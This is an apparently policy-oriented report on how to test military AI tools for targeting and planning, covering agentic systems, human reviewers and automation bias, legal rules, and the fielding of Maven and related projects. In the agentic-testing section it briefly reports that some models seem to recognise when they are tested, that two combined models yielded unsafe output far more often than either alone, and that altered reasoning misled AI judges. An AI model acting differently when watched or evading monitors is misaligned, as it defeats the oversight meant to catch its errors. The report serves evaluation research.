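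A plan can read well and still contain simple faults. In an Army War College game that Wilcox and Metcalf describe, Donovan proposed a plan that looked sound but ignored resource limits, and the players took half an hour to notice. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* reports that Donovan guessed movement times instead of calculating them. Faults of this kind are the easiest to fix, because ordinary software can do the calculations and reject any plan that fails them.

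General-purpose models have since done well on broader tests of military thinking. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that four commercial models passed the War College's oral examination in early 2026 without its core course materials. Because the examiners could improvise their questions, the examination revealed differences between the models that general benchmarks had missed. But a model, like an officer, can pass an oral examination and still write a timetable that does not work.

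### When the planner is an agent

Some newer planning tools are agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own sources and tools, and may remember earlier sessions. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing test methods suit agents. They extracted 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They found that the practices rest on eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken.

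| What testers usually assume | Why it is less safe with an agent |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent makes up new actions as it goes |
| They can specify the inputs beforehand | It decides which sources to consult |
| The connected tools and platforms are fixed | New ones can join after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over |
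| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory can change behaviour without a new software version |
| The objective stays the same | The agent changes its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents pass one another free-form text that nobody specified |
| An operator can supervise the system | It is hard to understand and may act too fast |

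One hypothetical example shows why sampling can fail. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that protects the main attack, one hour before the attack begins. A tester might class both as "unit reassignments" and examine only the harmless one. In another example, two staffs give the same planning agent the same problem and get different plans, though neither staff has made a mistake. Testers then have to measure how widely the plans vary, because they learn little about the next plan by judging one.

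Richard and colleagues conclude that agents weaken the argument in the assurance case, not the evidence or the claim. Some general-purpose models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

Although the published record does not support a broad claim that an agent is reliable, they still see a use for testing and set out ten narrower claims that a programme might be able to support as methods mature. Three of these concern what the agent may do: the agent has a limited role in stated conditions, testers can recognise a bad plan from the steps behind it even when the final answer looks acceptable, and software checks dangerous actions against explicit rules before they happen. For instance, a rule could block any strike order that lacked a named officer's authorisation.

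Three more claims deal with change over time. Testers would run the agent repeatedly from the same starting memory to learn how much it normally varies, so that they could recognise a real change. They would then trace the cause of such a change and decide whether the agent had adapted sensibly or drifted from its goal. They would also show that a correction reaches every part of the system that relied on the old information, and does so in time for the mission. One proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the certified agent and compare its answers with those of the agent in use.

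The remaining four apply to groups of agents. The programme would have to measure how the group differs from its individual agents, observe the messages between agents, trace failures to their origin and detect behaviour that appears only in the group. Testers can insert a known error into one agent's message and see how far it spreads. Such tests matter because a group can be unsafe even when each agent in it is safe. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output from a combination of two models 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent from either model alone.

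The evidence for these methods is uneven. Many come from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command, though classified programmes may have better methods. AI judges are a particular concern, since one study found that changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, could raise their false positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues inferred the eight weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods instead of testing an agent. They did not examine the claim that people can supervise an agent, leaving it for later research.

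Their study excludes rule-based systems, classical machine learning and generative tools that answer once and keep no memory. It therefore doesn't cover the launcher detector, which several of the eight problems hardly affect. A frozen version of the detector has the same objective every day, does not choose its own images and normally gives the same answer to the same image. But its test results can still go out of date, and they reveal little about how well a planning tool will use the detector's output. Limiting a system's role, blocking forbidden actions in software and giving test evidence an expiry date would help with narrow systems too. Programme staff also need to notice when a tool is no longer narrow. If developers let a planning tool remember earlier sessions and choose its own sources, most of the eight problems apply to it, even if its task and name stay the same.

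## Does a human decision-maker reduce the testing that is needed?

A human reviewer can reduce the testing that software needs, but only for errors that the reviewer sees and has the time and evidence to recognise. Testers also have to measure how many errors the reviewer catches, so part of the testing shifts from the software to the people who use it.

### What a reviewer can save

The case for early fielding is that software can make frequent mistakes and still be safe to use if an officer checks every output.

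Suppose a tool recommends 1,000 targets and 10 per cent of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the 100 errors lets 20 through, and one who catches 40 per cent lets 60 through. If e is the tool's error rate and c is the share of errors that the reviewer catches:

share of recommendations that are wrong but approved = e × (1 − c)

A programme could use a human reviewer to shorten its tests. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the tool alone is wrong at most 1 per cent of the time takes 299 trials without a failure. With a reviewer, the programme could instead show that the tool is wrong at most 10 per cent of the time and that the reviewer misses at most 10 per cent of its errors, because 10 per cent of 10 per cent is 1 per cent. Each claim takes 36 trials without a failure for 95 per cent confidence in both together, so the total falls to 72.

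However, the reviewer has to catch all 36 errors in that test, and someone who catches 95 per cent of errors has only a 16 per cent chance of catching all 36. The test errors must also resemble those the tool makes in service. A reviewer may catch every obvious error, such as a tank shown in a lake, and still approve a strike on a launcher that left the site last week.

Human reviewers who check only what the software flags cannot catch what it misses. In the earlier example, the launcher detector searched 10,000 vehicles, found 95 of the 100 launchers and wrongly flagged 99 other vehicles. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the false flags leaves about 20 of them, which raises the share of correct flags from 49 to 83 per cent. But the reviewer never sees the five launchers the detector missed. If an analyst checked 500 of the 9,806 unflagged vehicles at random, the chance of finding any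 of the five in the sample would be only about one in four. The programme therefore has to test the detector's miss rate as thoroughly as it would without a reviewer.

Commanders who use planning tools have the same problem. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes workflows in which AI determines which options reach a commander. An officer who sees three plans can reject them all, but may never think of a better one.

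### Time for each decision

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds for a single reviewer. Giving each target more time takes more staff.

| Time per target | Reviewers on duty at once | People needed for eight-hour shifts |
|---|---:|---:|
| 86 seconds | 1 | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 4 | 12 |
| 10 minutes | 7 | 21 |
| 30 minutes | 21 | 63 |
| 1 hour | 42 | 126 |

These are minimum figures. They assume that targets arrive evenly through the day and that reviewers take no breaks and do nothing else.

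Armies often buy such software to reduce staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. If each cell handled 1,000 targets a day and each person worked an eight-hour shift, the larger cell would have about 16 hours of staff time per target and the smaller one less than 10 minutes. The software does much of the work the larger staff did, but people in the larger cell could also notice one another's mistakes.

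AI can increase the number of targets faster than a military can add staff to review them. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. At that rate, the same reviewers would have less than 1 per cent as much time for each target.

### How people respond to the software's advice

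Researchers have found that some people trust software too much and others too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice that there is good reason to follow.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people respond to AI advice in a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those at middle levels and 16 per cent among those at the highest. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little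 knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences are modest, though, and switching was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right.

Kahn and her colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

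| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Wrongly followed the AI, as a share of all rounds examined | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all rounds examined | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may be the reason, but they did not test this. The cadets also knew more about AI, took the survey three years later, and were much better at the task. The civilians' practice scores were barely better than guessing between two answers. The difference in how often the groups followed wrong advice remained after adjusting statistically for practice scores and AI background.

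The last row of the table probably exaggerates how much people distrusted the AI. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

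Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested than when they described it as still in testing, even though the advice was equally likely to be wrong in both cases. An official announcement that a tool has passed its tests could therefore make the people who check its advice less watchful.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two other military experiments that found no automation bias. In them, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information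 removed the difference. He calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

People can approve fewer of a machine's recommendations without getting better at telling good ones from bad. A reviewer who rejected 80 per cent of the 1,000 recommendations at random would stop about 80 of the 100 wrong ones, but about 10 per cent of the approved strikes would still be wrong. The disappearance of the gap also does not show that more detail led to better decisions, because people may have become more willing to approve any recommendation, good or bad.

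In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets in Australia 12 short video clips each and asked them to decide whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips had right or wrong labels like those of an object detector, and others had none. The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the cadets made the correct choice. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and the researchers had warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong. If the cadets did ignore the labels, an army that bought such a detector would have gained nothing from its correct labels.

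People seem to resist bad advice best when they can check it themselves. The Australian cadets could see whether the person held a rifle or a camera. Participants in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, had to identify enemies and civilians under uncertainty in a simulated drone mission, and they reversed their judgements when a robot disagreed at random. An officer reviewing a ranked target list may be closer to the second situation, with only the system's own summary to look at.

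The aircraft experiments may also understate automation bias because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using a detector usually sees the image with the box already drawn. About half the advice was also wrong, far more than anyone would accept from a fielded tool. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

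Improving the software can therefore make the final result worse. Suppose developers reduce the tool's error rate from 10 to 4 per cent, but the reviewer relaxes and catches 40 per cent of errors instead of 80. The errors that get through rise from 20 to 24 per thousand. A test of the software alone would show only the drop in the tool's error rate.

Too much distrust of a system can be as deadly as too much trust. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

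### Testing people and software together

Because of these effects, testers cannot predict how well a team will perform by testing the software and assuming its users are careful. A report from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) finds uncertainties and biases in the tool, its user and the interaction between them. Testers can examine all three by giving ordinary operators a realistic stream of recommendations with planted errors, and recording how many bad recommendations they approve and how many good ones they reject. The same operators should also do the task without the software. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, cites research in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone.

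Such a test takes a lot of staff time. If reviewers catch about 80 per cent of errors, measuring that figure to within 5 percentage points requires about 246 planted errors. At a realistic error rate of 10 per cent, the reviewers would have to review 2,460 recommendations, which would take 410 hours at ten minutes each. At an error rate of 1 per cent, they would need 4,100 hours.

Testers could save time by making half the recommendations wrong, but the reviewers would soon become suspicious and catch more errors than they would in service. A unit could instead plant a few errors a day in routine exercises over several months. It would need to spread them across many reviewers, since showing 246 errors to three officers would reveal little about how well other reviewers catch them.

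The test workload also has to be realistic, including the time needed to reject a recommendation. Suppose approving a target takes 60 seconds and rejecting one takes 5 minutes, because the reviewer has to write an explanation. If 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong and the reviewer rejects all of them, the average is 84 seconds, just within the 86 available. If the enemy adopts new camouflage and the error rate rises to 20 per cent, the average becomes 108 seconds, and a day's targets take 30 hours to review. Reviewers are then under more pressure to approve without checking just as the tool is making more errors, and a test run only at the normal error rate would not reveal this.

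A second reviewer helps more if the two check different evidence. If each reviewer catches 80 of every 100 errors and their misses are independent, only 4 errors get past both. But if 15 of the 100 errors are impossible to spot from the information on the screen, a second person looking at the same screen reduces the number that get through only from 20 to about 15. Finding the rest takes another source, such as a fresh image or a call to a unit near the target.

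Reviewers also need to know which information came from a machine. According to the NZ Herald, some officers in Israel's intelligence service worried that machine learning was hiding flaws, and reports to senior leaders did not show how the intelligence was derived. A commander who receives two reports that agree may think they confirm each other even if both come from the same program.

Confidence figures can help reviewers divide their time. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 recommendations have low confidence and contain 70 of the 100 errors. A single reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each of the other 800 has more than 5 minutes left for each doubtful one. But if the figures are badly calibrated, most of the errors may be among the 800 that get 30 seconds. Explanations carry a similar risk. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations could increase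 misplaced trust, particularly among people who knew little about AI. The better designs encouraged users to verify the output independently. Testers can compare versions of a display by showing the same planted errors on each.

They can test training in the same way, by giving it to half the operators first. This would help to show whether West Point's teaching caused the cadets' better results. A short introductory course might do harm, because Horowitz and Kahn found the most switching among people with a moderate AI background. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that operators' skills may decline as they come to depend on the software. Repeating the planted-error test at each of the regular certifications that CSET recommends would show whether this is happening.

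An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, suggests procedures that units could try, including a second authority for strikes above a set level of risk and a list of five questions for the legal officer. The first question is whether the commander can identify the target as lawful without relying on the AI. In the article's scenario, a commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike and a legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The article reports no trial results, so it doesn't show whether five questions in 30 seconds would catch errors or become rote.

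### Whether existing rules already cover decision support

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argue that decision-support systems have escaped the scrutiny that the Pentagon applies to autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this gap to a mistaken assumption that such software leaves human judgement intact. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, also urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons.

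The IAPS memo proposes extending the directive so that a named person is accountable for each engagement involving AI recommendations, the software keeps readable records of its reasoning, and lawyers must review the software as a "means or method of warfare". Operators would also have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting process. If there were four stages and each review took ten minutes, 1,000 targets a day would require 28 reviewers on duty at all times. An army that accepted this rule would have to hire many more people or strike fewer targets.

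Others think existing law already covers these systems. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* points to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires attackers to verify that their targets are military objectives. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but customary law also requires precautions in attack. The United States and several other countries adopted the 2023 political declaration on military AI, which likewise says that its use must comply with humanitarian law, as the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* notes.

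An article in JUSTICE, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, makes a similar argument about Israel. It argues that AI tools have not changed the principle that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force, and that the intelligence directorate has explicit procedures for its analysts. The article also acknowledges automation bias and that it is hard to understand how some systems reach their outputs.

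How people review an AI system's recommendations in practice is disputed. The Cove describes reports that Israeli personnel approved Lavender's recommendations after about 20 seconds, a rate at which one person could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours. The Israeli military called the figures in the original reporting "baseless in fact". Kahn and colleagues also think the early accounts of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If commanders knowingly set a low confidence threshold, slower review by junior staff would not necessarily have changed the results, because the staff would have been applying the policy correctly.

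Existing law is clearer about who is responsible for an unlawful strike than about what evidence an army needs before it fields the software. A duty to verify targets does not set the share of planted errors a team must catch. But the gap is narrower than the IAPS memo may suggest. The Pentagon's general rules for testing AI do not exempt a system because a person makes the final decision, and Congress has called for a standard framework for assessing AI models. Adding decision support to the directive on autonomous weapons would bring more attention from senior officials, but it would not by itself produce a test of how reviewers perform under pressure.

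A more useful rule would limit each system to the staffing and workload it was tested with. If a team had shown it could catch errors with ten minutes per target, a commander who doubled the rate of targets without adding reviewers would exceed the tested workload and need new evidence.

Shereshevsky raises a separate problem that catching more errors would not solve. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike every target. Software that finds far more of them could increase destruction even if every recommendation were correct. With Yuval Shany, he proposes stricter limits for strikes that rely on decision support, such as presuming a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. He presents the argument as theoretical and acknowledges that a defender might respond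 by moving more of its forces among civilians.

Existing rules may close some of the legal gap. The legal scholar Mimran, quoted by AFCEA, regards Israel's Gospel system as a decision-support tool because commanders can disregard its recommendations, but still classes it as a means of warfare. On that view, the legal reviews that many states already carry out for new weapons would apply to it. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 requires such reviews for new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The Cove notes that lawyers are still debating whether a decision-support system needs another review each time its model is updated or replaced. The people who check the system's recommendations would also need to be tested again, because a new model may make mistakes that they have not learned to spot.

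## How long have real systems taken to reach users?

New tools have reached some American headquarters within days, but broad use has taken years. Project Maven, the best-documented case, began in 2017 as a way to find objects in drone video. By September 2026, more than 100,000 people were using the system that grew out of it, and US forces had relied on it in a major war. The officials who praise it cite users, targets and speed, so it is much clearer when the system became widely used than when, or whether, it became dependable.

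### Project Maven from 2017 to 2026

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that before Maven, intelligence analysts often spent 16-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Maven's engineers built models that flagged objects of interest so that analysts would know where to look. This was a good first task for AI because the military had a lot of video and a person could usually check whether a flagged object was there. However, the accuracy figures from the first combat trials appear to conflict.

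Stanley says that good detection was not enough because analysts still had to move between eight unconnected screens and many PowerPoint slides. The team therefore placed engineers beside them to learn how they worked. The resulting product, the Maven Smart System, comes from the data company Palantir. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes how the system brings satellite images, radar, flight paths, ship trackers and classified intelligence into one interface.

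The army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the Smart System in August 2020, three years after Project Maven began. By 2022 it was relying on the system for targeting. That year, the Pentagon was dividing up Maven, which had started under its intelligence office, and moving parts of it to the Chief Digital and AI Office. It could not finish the transfer because Congress had not passed a full budget and the stopgap law did not fund such moves. An official quoted in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) called this the one thing that had prevented the whole transition, so the delay is not evidence that the software was unready.

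Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg did not order officials to make the Smart System a programme of record, with its own place in the budget, until March 2026. The deadline was the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. Eight days before it, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) still described the change as an order. Stanley told Congress that traditional programmes of record are built for scale, not speed, and often delivered tools that were obsolete on arrival. Maven had avoided that route for years, but the trouble in 2022 showed that a tool a whole military depends on needs steady funding.

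The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted by Harper. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October. Stanley wants to extend AI of this kind to more than three million people across the department, and 100,000 is about 3 per cent of that number.

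The user counts are hard to reconcile. In May, Stanley reported more than 50,000 users and a four-fold increase. A four-fold increase to 50,000 would mean starting from about 12,500, but the other official's figure for January was already 50,000. The two men may have been counting different groups, or one may have counted accounts while the other counted people who log in.

The task has also changed. According to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, the Smart System supported logistics, readiness and budgeting by September. So nobody has nine years' experience of the present system, although the name Maven has been in use that long. Success at spotting lorries in drone video is little evidence that the system can plan a supply route.

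### The campaign against Iran

The US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck after 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is an average of about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

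Reports differ on how many of the first 1,000 targets came from software. According to The Decoder's summary, the Washington Post reported that the Smart System, with Anthropic's language model Claude inside it, had suggested "hundreds" of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, credit it with generating and prioritising roughly 1,000. Planners may have listed many Iranian bases years earlier, and ranking an old list is much easier than finding a thousand new targets in a day.

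A few days into the war, the Pentagon had not explained exactly how it was using the AI, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). Senior officials later said they had relied on the Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, the Arms Control Association reports. The Guardian (also summarised by The Decoder) adds that the system takes munition stocks into account and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. Each of these uses would need its own test, because a tool that matches weapons to targets very well could still assess the legality of a strike poorly.

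In his May testimony, Stanley said that the Smart System and a related data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets and cut targeting "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said that synchronising targeting in the region now took hours instead of weeks. Both may be true if the seconds refer to a step done by computer and the hours to work that several staffs must coordinate. The hours figure is probably closer to how long a commander waits.

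Stanley's statement gives no error rate, count of mistaken strikes or comparison with similar operations planned without the software, although he told the subcommittee, "The question now is not whether it works." Striking 13,000 targets in 38 days doesn't show that the software is accurate, because a force with an inaccurate targeting tool could strike as many in the same time.

Collecting the missing evidence need not take long. If investigators picked 299 of the 13,000 targets at random and found that each had been what its file described, then by the zero-failure formula they could claim with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of the targets were wrong. Up to 130 targets could still have been mistaken. The investigators would need to check each sampled target against recent images or other evidence from outside its original file.

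### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Arms Control Association puts the deaths at more than 170, most of them students. A preliminary US military investigation found that the United States was responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). The school building had once belonged to the Iranian base next to it, and officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. A Washington Post report reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

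Later reports suggest people had a chance to catch the mistake. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

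Most of this comes from unnamed officials. The same official said independent investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. In early July the Pentagon had still not formally released any findings, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), a reprint of an Associated Press investigation. Members of Congress demanded their release on 13 July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

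The evidence is fairly strong that an American missile hit the school and that old data helped to cause the mistake. These accounts neither establish nor rule out that Maven or Claude chose the school, ranked it or cleared it for attack.

The remedy depends on the answer. If the software ranked an entry that was already wrong, up-to-date records might have saved the school, but a more accurate ranking model would not have. If officers dismissed a warning from the platform, the software would have passed a test that didn't include them. A third possibility is that faster targeting left too little time for re-verification, in which case AI could have contributed without producing any wrong output. The word "expediency" fits that explanation but is weak evidence for it, because people skipped checks under pressure long before they had AI.

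Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That criticism holds whether or not AI was involved. The strike also cannot provide an error rate for AI-assisted targeting, because nobody has published how many targets software proposed or how many of them were wrong.

### Tools built in days

US Transportation Command, which transports troops and cargo around the world, moved much faster during the same war. It put data scientists on the floor of its operations centre for the first time and asked them to turn staff officers' problems into working prototypes within 24 hours. They built roughly 33 apps on the Smart System in the first two weeks, the command's chief data and AI officer told Vincent.

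One app searched incoming State Department cables for news that might affect the command, such as a country restricting overflights. Another summarised the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, a job that used to occupy four or five people for hours. The staff could see at once whether such a tool was convenient, but they would need longer to find out what it left out, because a summary that omits an important cable reads as smoothly as a complete one.

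Some of the prototypes were still in use in the autumn, which is a reasonable result for experiments that took a day to build. A bad app for summarising cargo movements can do only limited damage if the staff keep the original data. The apps could be built this quickly partly because years of earlier work had already put the data connections, security arrangements and user accounts in place on the Smart System, and the one-day figure doesn't include that work.

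### Agent Network

Agent Network is a newer and broader project. Its AI agents are supposed to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, made it one of seven "pace-setting projects" in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026. The strategy ordered a first demonstration by users within six months, which put the deadline at 9 July.

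The Pentagon unveiled the project on 25 June, two weeks before that deadline, according to MeriTalk. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* lists three regional commands, Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, as partners. The department promises rigorous testing throughout development and fielding, and says the network does not select or strike targets by itself.

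Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed its deadline for first demonstrations across the pace-setting projects and had said nothing about their status. They may well be right, but a classified demonstration could have happened unannounced. A short delay would not mean much, because six months is very little time to build a tool that covers everything from campaign planning to strikes. A demonstration on 9 July would have shown only that some users could operate an early version.

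Stanley says his office now awards one flexible type of contract in as little as 45 days, down from years. This removes a real delay, but only before the contracted work begins. If Agent Network's agents remember earlier sessions and choose their own sources, testers will also face most of the problems that Richard and colleagues identified.

### A slower army programme

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is on a much longer schedule. It is meant to replace the army's separate command systems with shared data, applications, computing and communications, from individual soldiers up to corps headquarters. The army tested it monthly with one division from August 2025 to March 2026, then held larger events. The army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, seven years after the first monthly test, according to *Army Modernization*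 (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) reports that on 29 July 2026 the army announced NGC2 was ready to scale across the force. Three weeks later, GAO found that the army was poorly placed to judge whether it could meet the 2032 goal, because it had no detailed schedule of which units would get the equipment in which year and no estimate of the programme's lifetime cost. Both statements can be true, because a prototype can work in an exercise before the army knows when it can supply the rest of its headquarters.

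NGC2 has produced more public test evidence than the quicker projects. The army's test command wrote detailed reports on several events, and GAO describes one from January and February 2026. The report found progress in AI applications and in sharing data with allies, and that the communications were resilient and effective, although the event had not stressed them to full capacity. These conditions were easier than those an enemy would try to create, and later tests were to examine how the system copes with jammed or broken connections.

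The comparison with Maven is still rough. Fielding NGC2 includes buying radios, satellite antennas and computers and installing them in vehicles, while a headquarters with a suitable network can start using the Smart System once it has accounts. Most of the seven years may have little to do with AI.

A simpler army project, C2 Fix, shows how much scope matters. It consists largely of commercial equipment and existing components, with software that shows commanders a shared map of the battlefield. The army tested it in 2024 and 2025 and had given it to three divisions and part of a fourth by fiscal year 2026. The tests led to recommendations that a software trial would not have produced, such as strengthening and waterproofing the kits for mud and dense forest.

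The U.S. Air Force's planning tools are at an earlier stage, although they were faster than people in the DASH trials. In July 2026, 15 months after the first trial, developers were still testing them in an unclassified setting. The Air Force says the tools' design should allow a secure move to classified networks.

### Comparing the dates

| System | Start | First use | Formal status | Breadth of task | Published test evidence |
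|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven's video models | 2017 | Early combat trials | Pentagon dividing up the project in 2022 | Finding objects in drone video | Conflicting accuracy figures |
| Maven Smart System | Grew out of Project Maven | August 2020, one corps | Ordered to become a programme of record by 30 September 2026 | Targeting, logistics, readiness and budgeting | Press reports of accuracy on tanks; official figures on users and speed |
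| Transportation Command's apps | Start of the Iran war, 2026 | Within two weeks | Prototypes on the Smart System | One small task each | Time saved |
| Agent Network | January 2026 | Demonstration due 9 July 2026, reportedly missed | Pace-setting project | From campaign planning to strikes | Testing promised |
| NGC2 | Prototype agreements by August 2025 | Division tests from August 2025 | Tentative full release by end of fiscal 2032 | Army command network, including hardware | Army test reports, summarised by GAO |
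| Air force planning tools | First DASH trial, April 2025 | Still in experiments in July 2026 | Experimental | Recommending actions and drafting plans | Speed and validity in unclassified trials |

The Smart System has the most complete set of dates. One corps was relying on it about two years after the first experiment, and every combatant command had licences after about five and a half. These intervals don't reliably predict how long the next tool will take. Later projects may move faster because they can reuse Maven's data connections, but many also attempt much harder tasks.

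The first users were not typical either. XVIII Airborne Corps and Transportation Command were enthusiastic early adopters, and Transportation Command had engineers in the room who could fix a problem the same day. A Marine unit that got access in October 2026 may have had only an account and a training course. If a tool works well for enthusiasts, the next test is whether it works for a unit that did not ask for it.

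Well-known systems also tend to be the ones that survived. According to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, the Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. Armed forces had fielded those too, so a fair average would include them. Leaving out unfinished programmes also distorts the average. Suppose three programmes start together, two reach broad use after four and six years, and the third is still unfinished after nine. The two finished programmes took five years on average, but the average for all three will be more than six.

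Secrecy makes it harder to know how large these distortions are. The Pentagon may have thorough classified tests of the Smart System or very few, and outsiders could not easily tell which. The public evidence about Israel's Lavender system is weaker still, because it comes mainly from journalists' interviews. Interviews can show that analysts used a system in war, but they are a poor basis for dating its development or measuring its errors.

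Heavy use is some evidence that a tool is useful, since busy officers tend to abandon software that wastes their time. The evidence is weaker when the tool has replaced the alternatives, as the Smart System has. Officers can also easily tell when a tool is slow, but they may never learn that a target it ranked highly was an empty building. Under the January strategy, officials must nevertheless base future funding mainly on measures of usage and mission impact. If "mission impact" doesn't account for errors, a fast tool with hidden faults could do well on both measures.

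Even a good record in the Iran war would apply only to the software US forces used there. The Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time and planned to keep Claude in the Smart System only until it found a replacement, according to Washington Post sources cited by Responsible Statecraft. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply advanced models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight, Kane and Chaudhry report.

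## Should systems be fielded first and tested in use?

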